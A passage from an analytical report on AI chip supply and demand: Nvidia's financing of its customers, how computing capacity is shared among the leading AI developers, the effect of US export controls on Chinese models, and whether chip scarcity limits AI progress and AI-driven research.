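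The forecasts for 2030 fit together less well. If hyperscalers bought 55% of the $1.4 trillion accelerator market that AMD forecasts, they would spend $770 billion on accelerators, or 64% of the capital expenditure that analysts expect. The other 36% would have to pay for buildings, power equipment, CPUs and networking. If they spent about a quarter of their total on long-lived assets, as Microsoft recently did, only about a tenth would be left for other equipment. Either hyperscalers will spend much more than analysts expect, or other buyers will become more important, or AMD's forecast is too high. Analysts' forecasts have so far been too low even a year ahead, so their figure for 2030 deserves little weight.

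Epoch AI's trend, in which capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, implies faster growth than either. Spending on accelerators in 2026 comes to roughly $420 billion if networking makes up a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue and Nvidia has three quarters of the market by value. AMD's forecast of $1.4 trillion in 2030 would be 3.3 times as much. If the price of computing also fell 38% a year, as it did before 2022, capacity sold would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Keeping up 2.5-fold growth until 2030 would require more spending than AMD expects or a faster fall in prices.

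Limited supply could slow growth before weaker spending does. Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). TSMC plans new 3 nm factories, but most of them will add little output before 2028.

### Customers that Nvidia helps to pay

Critics accuse Nvidia of circular financing, which means funding customers who then buy its chips. If Nvidia is funding part of its own demand, its sales overstate how much computing others are willing to pay for. By July 2026, Nvidia held equity investments worth $99 billion and had promised to invest another $25 billion. It says the recipients of the promised money include AI developers and companies that finance data centres.

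Nvidia also helps customers without giving them cash. In one arrangement, a neocloud buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, which reduces what Nvidia owes. These promises totaled $36 billion in July. Nvidia will pay the most when few other customers want the capacity, which is also when its own chip sales are likely to be weak.

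In the largest arrangement, made in August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will rent 4.25 gigawatts of capacity from the developer SB Energy. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating.

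Gerut reports that Kress denied in August that Nvidia was making loans. Guarantees are different from loans, but they leave Nvidia with part of a lender's risk. Nvidia says that neoclouds and AI developers have strong demand but can't get long-term financing as cheaply as large, established companies. Banks have judged that a buyer that needs its supplier's guarantee might not be able to pay, even if it has plenty of customers.

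It is hard to measure how much of Nvidia's current revenue depends on such help. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue, so this money could have directly funded at most 24% of its sales. Some of it probably went to companies that don't buy chips. But an investment from Nvidia can also help a customer borrow far more from others, and this calculation leaves out chips bought with those loans. The Ohio guarantee can't explain current sales, because the first building there opens in fiscal 2029.

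Nvidia's customers have also started to pay later. Between January and July, the amount they owed rose from 51 to 60 days' worth of sales. Nvidia attributes this to longer payment terms for customers with good credit ratings on large contracts. Those buyers can probably pay, but a company with far more demand than it can meet would not normally need to offer easier terms. Nvidia may have agreed to them in return for larger and longer orders.

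### The share price and the money from users

Nvidia's shares fell more than 36% in the month before its November results (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). This is weak evidence about demand, partly because Nvidia was also in a leadership crisis. On 8 November, its independent directors opened an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed. Huang resigned four days later, and the board reinstated him on 22 November. Shares in other AI companies had also fallen, so investors were not worried only about Huang. But share prices reflect expectations about many years, so they can drop without any fall in orders.

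The fall in share prices could still reduce demand from AI companies that depend on investors and guarantees. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI developer contributes a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

AI companies' income from their users matters more in the long run. Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2027 will be about $393 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs its owners $79 billion a year. If buildings, electricity, other equipment and a profit double that, the owners need about $160 billion a year from their customers. Cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $61 billion higher than a year earlier, or $244 billion at an annual rate. By this test, income from customers has kept up with the purchases so far.

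Some of that income came from AI developers spending investors' money. OpenAI planned to increase its computing budget by about $33 billion in 2026. If Anthropic's budget grew in proportion to its size, the two companies accounted for roughly a quarter of the increase in cloud spending, and other customers accounted for the rest. Both developers' revenue is also rising quickly, so they can pay for more of their computing themselves.

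Cloud spending will find it harder to keep up with chip sales next year. If data centre products make up the same share of Nvidia's revenue, it will sell about $690 billion of them in fiscal 2028, and their owners will need about $280 billion a year from customers. Cloud spending would have to grow about 41% over the year to provide that. It is growing 55% now, so growth could slow somewhat without leaving chips idle. In fiscal 2029, spending would have to rise by a similar amount again even if Nvidia's sales stopped growing. Nvidia will also have to pay that year for at least $88 billion of supplies that it ordered before July 2026.

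## How chip supply has affected the pace of AI progress

Chip shortages have probably delayed AI progress by months rather than years. The leading developers increased their computing capacity about fourfold a year during the shortage. They grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it, and can probably keep doing so for another two to five years. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, but by most measures their best models trail the American ones by only four to seven months. Smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the outputs of American models have helped them keep up.

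### From chips to capability

AI developers use chips to train models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to run the trained models, which is called inference. Inference also affects capability directly, because a model usually does better on a hard task if it can produce more text while working on it.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of chip supply on a developer's computing capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. New chips also come into use quickly. CoreWeave took about three months to install them in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

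Outsiders know less about how developers divide their capacity. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released. A developer short of chips can therefore usually still carry out its most important training run, and is more likely to cut experiments or limit how much its customers can use.

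The effect of computing power on AI capability is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Models improved over the same period, but so did training methods and data, so the trend alone says little about how much of the improvement came from compute.

The timing of AI progress gives mixed evidence that chip supply drives it. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests of AI models, rose about 8.2 points a year until early 2024 and 15.5 points a year after that, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Over the same period, growth in new computing capacity slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Many of the chips sold in 2023 went into use in 2024, so that surge may have started the faster progress, but it can't easily explain why progress stayed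 fast after chip growth slowed. Around the same time, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models on reasoning problems by trial and error, which is at least as plausible a cause.

### How much of the world's computing the leading developers use

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column assumes that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were in use worldwide, which is the total if chips come into use three months after they are sold.

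| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Leading developers together used about 38% of total AI computing power, or roughly half if chips take six months to come into use. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and uses such as choosing which posts and adverts people see on social media. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore treats this remainder as capacity that leading developers can buy or rent away from others.

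In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Its entire cloud computing bill for 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

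It is less certain that the leading developers outgrew the industry in 2025. By Epoch AI's main method, which relies on disclosed power capacity, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5-fold that year while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, which divides OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices. Its result for the end of 2025 is nearly the same, 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but its result for 2024 is higher, 506,000. This implies that OpenAI's capacity grew only 3.2-fold, barely faster than the world's stock. The first method is more reliable because it needs fewer assumptions. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo about the company that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

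### Why training compute grew faster than the stock of chips

The world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold. The two can differ because several factors multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in the world's stock × growth in the share used for one run × growth in the run's length × gain from lower precision

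Dividing 5 by 3.3 leaves a factor of about 1.5 a year for the last three terms. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest training runs got about 40% longer each year, which accounts for most of that factor. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also doubles a chip's speed. The stock figures don't show this gain because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed. Spread over five years, the doubling adds 15% a year. Longer runs and lower precision together give a factor of 1.6 (1.4 × 1.15), slightly more than the 1.5 to be explained.

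A single training run may therefore not have taken a growing share of the world's chips. This calculation is rough, partly because the growth rates cover different years. If training compute grew sixfold a year, the top of its range, a rising share would have to explain some of the growth.

Longer training runs and lower numerical precision cannot keep adding to the growth in training compute, because runs would soon take more than a year and Epoch AI sees little or no room to lower precision further. The stock of AI chips is also growing more slowly, at about 2.6-fold a year. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of the world's chips would then have to grow 1.9-fold a year.

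That share started very low. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. If it lasted 100 days and used 8-bit numbers at 40% of the chips' rated speed, it needed about 72,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of all those sold by the end of 2024. With 16-bit numbers, it needed twice as many. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but developers have disclosed little about newer models.

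OpenAI has 11% of the world's working capacity and uses half of that for research, so it could put at most 5% to 6% of the world's chips into one training run. Starting from 1%, its largest run would reach that limit in about two and a half years if its computing power grew fivefold a year, and in about four years if it grew fourfold. A run that size would leave no research chips for experiments, so in practice the limit would come earlier unless OpenAI's share of the world's chips kept rising.

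### How long a developer's share can keep rising

The time until a rising share runs out depends on the two growth rates:

years = ln(highest possible share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming that together they start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates.

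| Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Share doubles in | Share goes from 20% to 80% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

A small slowdown in chip production would therefore make the two developers run out of room to increase their share of AI computing much sooner. If the world's AI computing kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year and theirs kept quadrupling, they would hold 80% of it by about 2029. They are unlikely to get that far, because Google and Meta need chips for their own models and products. If the practical limit is 50%, they would reach it in about two years.

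After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling capacity every year would then require capital expenditure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off, progress would continue, because companies would still add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers would find better ways to use them.

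### Better algorithms and chips suited to inference

Developers can compensate for scarce chips by getting more out of each one. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on that level. This range is too wide to be useful for forecasting, but even a ninefold annual drop is much faster than the growth in the number of chips. Part of the drop comes from cheaper hardware, and part from smaller models that match the performance of older, larger ones.

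Better algorithms can partly offset a chip shortage. Suppose they triple what developers can do with each unit of training compute every year, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer's chip supply grows fourfold a year, its effective compute grows 12-fold. If chip growth drops to 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 7.8-fold and capability rises about 17% more slowly. Without better algorithms, the same drop would slow the rise in capability by 31%.

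This treats algorithms and chips as independent, which they aren't. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of chips slows both.

During inference, a chip's memory often matters more than its rated speed. A model processes the user's whole request at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

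Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as an example. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs can read 576,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack can share each pass among many users. For requests of 8,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit only when there are about 870 users at once. For requests of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 users.

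AI agents work with much longer texts than ordinary chatbots because they keep a record of everything they have read and done. SemiAnalysis says these long texts strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests are 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when they are 128,000 tokens long. The memory shortage therefore restricts agents more than chatbots.

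Newer chips have more and faster memory, which helped the world's capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing faster still. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of inference grows 3.4-fold a year if model size and request length stay fixed, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and supply at 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens. At these growth rates, demand would overtake supply in five months to three years.

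The comparison leaves out the 60% of computing capacity that isn't Blackwell, and developers need some of their Blackwell chips for research. Demand also depends on price. If chips run short, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones, which would soon be as good as today's best models.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly relaxed them later that year. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. If the supply of chips determines how capable a country's models are, Chinese models should be far behind American ones.

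China has about a seventh as much computing capacity as the United States. American developers whose capacity grows fourfold a year had a seventh of their present capacity 17 months ago, so a rough estimate of Chinese developers' delay is 17 months. If better algorithms also triple the value of that capacity each year, and Chinese developers have equally good algorithms, the estimate falls to about nine months.

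The gap between open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and closed models is a fair proxy for how far Chinese models trail, because most of the best open models come from China. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap to competitors could reach nine months.

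China is much further behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site reached about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, a size the largest American site had passed 11 to 16 months earlier. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Google had a site that big by August 2024. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

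There are several reasons why Chinese models could be closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is, and each weakens the experiment.

Smuggling has given China more chips than export controls allow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which is roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the mix of chips resembles OpenAI's. National totals exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

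Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer copy abilities that someone else used their own computing to create. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models have narrowed the gap partly because American developers had enough chips to train the stronger models.

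Beijing has made the shortage worse with its own rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the US government licensed Nvidia to sell H200s on condition that buyers use them inside China, but Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad, and the first orders got stuck at customs. China's small share of computing is therefore partly a result of Beijing's own policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, considers a case in which 3 million H200s are exported to China in 2026. That would have more than doubled China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

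Chinese-made chips are a poor substitute for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese developers also prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

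In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell GPUs because its next model, K4, would be much larger than K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips in these data centres.

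Moonshot has since given up a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $150 million on computing in less than a day and a half.

These are forecasts, and Moonshot could find other chips or train smaller models. But if it expects releases to take twice as long, it evidently can't make up for lost chips with better algorithms alone. If chips matter as much as Moonshot thinks, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen during 2027. A wider gap wouldn't prove that a lack of chips caused it, because efforts by American companies and officials to stop distillation could also widen it.

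The export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but by less than one would expect from the difference in hardware. Their experience is better evidence of how limited chip supply affects developers who are catching up than of how it affects those at the frontier, who have no stronger model to copy.

### Fast progress in a year of shortage

Models improved quickly in 2026 although chips were scarce all year. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of intelligence tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model above its small Flash class, released about seven months earlier, scored 30.

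Google's Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal measure of capability, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Developers rarely name compute as a cause, and Google knows how many chips it used. But the company did not separate the effect of compute from that of organisational investment, and one model is a small sample.

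Argon also uses a lot of computing power after training. It averages 62,000 tokens per task on the index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score depends on having enough chips for inference. At launch, Google offered it only to selected users, which could reflect safety concerns as much as a lack of chips.

AI could progress quickly during the shortage because chip supply, though smaller than demand, was still growing 2.6-fold a year. The shortage's effect on the pace of progress is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if developers could have bought all the chips they wanted. If a developer's capacity quadruples every year, having twice as many chips would put it six months ahead. If better algorithms also make each chip three times as useful every year, doubling the chips would put it only about three months ahead.

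The actual shortfall may have been smaller than a factor of two. In June 2026, investors thought TSMC's packaging covered about 80% of demand. Meeting the other 20% would have given developers a quarter more chips, equal to about two months of growth in computing. But memory and wafers were probably scarcer than packaging, and the effects of a shortage add up over years. If the stock of chips had grown 3.3-fold a year for three years instead of 2.6-fold, it would now be twice as large.

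The shortage affected customers more than the leading developers' training programmes. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. In April, when Anthropic was limiting customers' use of its models, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record capital expenditure. Computing was getting cheaper, but usage rose faster than prices fell.

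Serving customers also takes chips away from research. In a hypothetical example, if the share of OpenAI's computing used for research fell from two thirds in 2024 to half in 2025, its research computing would have grown 3.4-fold, compared with 4.5-fold at a constant share. Revenue from those customers pays for later chips, so the trade-off is partly between research now and research in a year or two.

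Smaller developers and universities probably lost the most from the chip shortage, because they can't outbid a company that signs contracts for $15 billion a year. They ran fewer experiments as a result, which may have slowed progress in ways that the scores of the leading models don't reflect.

### Whether chips would limit AI that does AI research

Several developers use AI to help build new AI systems. If AI could do all the work of researchers, progress might speed up enormously, unless the supply of chips still limited experiments. People who study the question disagree about how strict that limit would be.

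The case for a strict limit is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for computations, and AI does everything else s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If half of research time is spent waiting and AI does the rest ten times faster, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, research would go only twice as fast. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time, research can go at most five times as fast.

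The opposing argument is that the share of time researchers spend waiting for computing can change. AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, or test ideas on small models instead of large ones. If the rest of the work became ten times as fast, a researcher who had spent half the time waiting could work 1.8 times as fast overall. If each useful result also needed only a quarter of the computing, the researcher could work 5.7 times as fast. However, methods that work in small models don't always work in large ones, and the large tests need more computing every year because the models keep growing.

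Chip supply is unlikely to limit the number of AI agents that can do research. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of inference capacity, 500 million tokens a second when working with very long texts, would be enough for 14 million agents writing 35 tokens a second. One per cent of that capacity would run 140,000 agents day and night, far more than the number of human researchers at the leading developers. The estimate assumes a model the size of Kimi K2.6, and larger models would need more chips. The agents' experiments would use up a developer's chips long before running the agents would.

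OpenAI's researchers already use AI heavily. Their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with roughly fourfold for OpenAI's computing capacity, so the growth will have to slow soon. The increase shows that researchers find agents useful, but not that research is going faster.

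Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this a few weeks later when he told the Financial Times that AI systems improving their successors had been a major factor in better models and faster releases, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

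Both could be true if automation shortened some steps, such as tuning and debugging, while others still set the overall pace. Experiments that need chips are a likely example, and Google's decision to credit compute for Argon's score fits that explanation. Slow human decisions or safety tests before a release could also limit the pace. A clearer test would give AI systems and human researchers the same number of chips and compare how much each group improved a large model.

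If chips are the limit, AI research could still speed up for a while as AI agents make training and inference more efficient, which has the same effect as adding chips. Chip production would increase much more slowly, because new factories take years to build.
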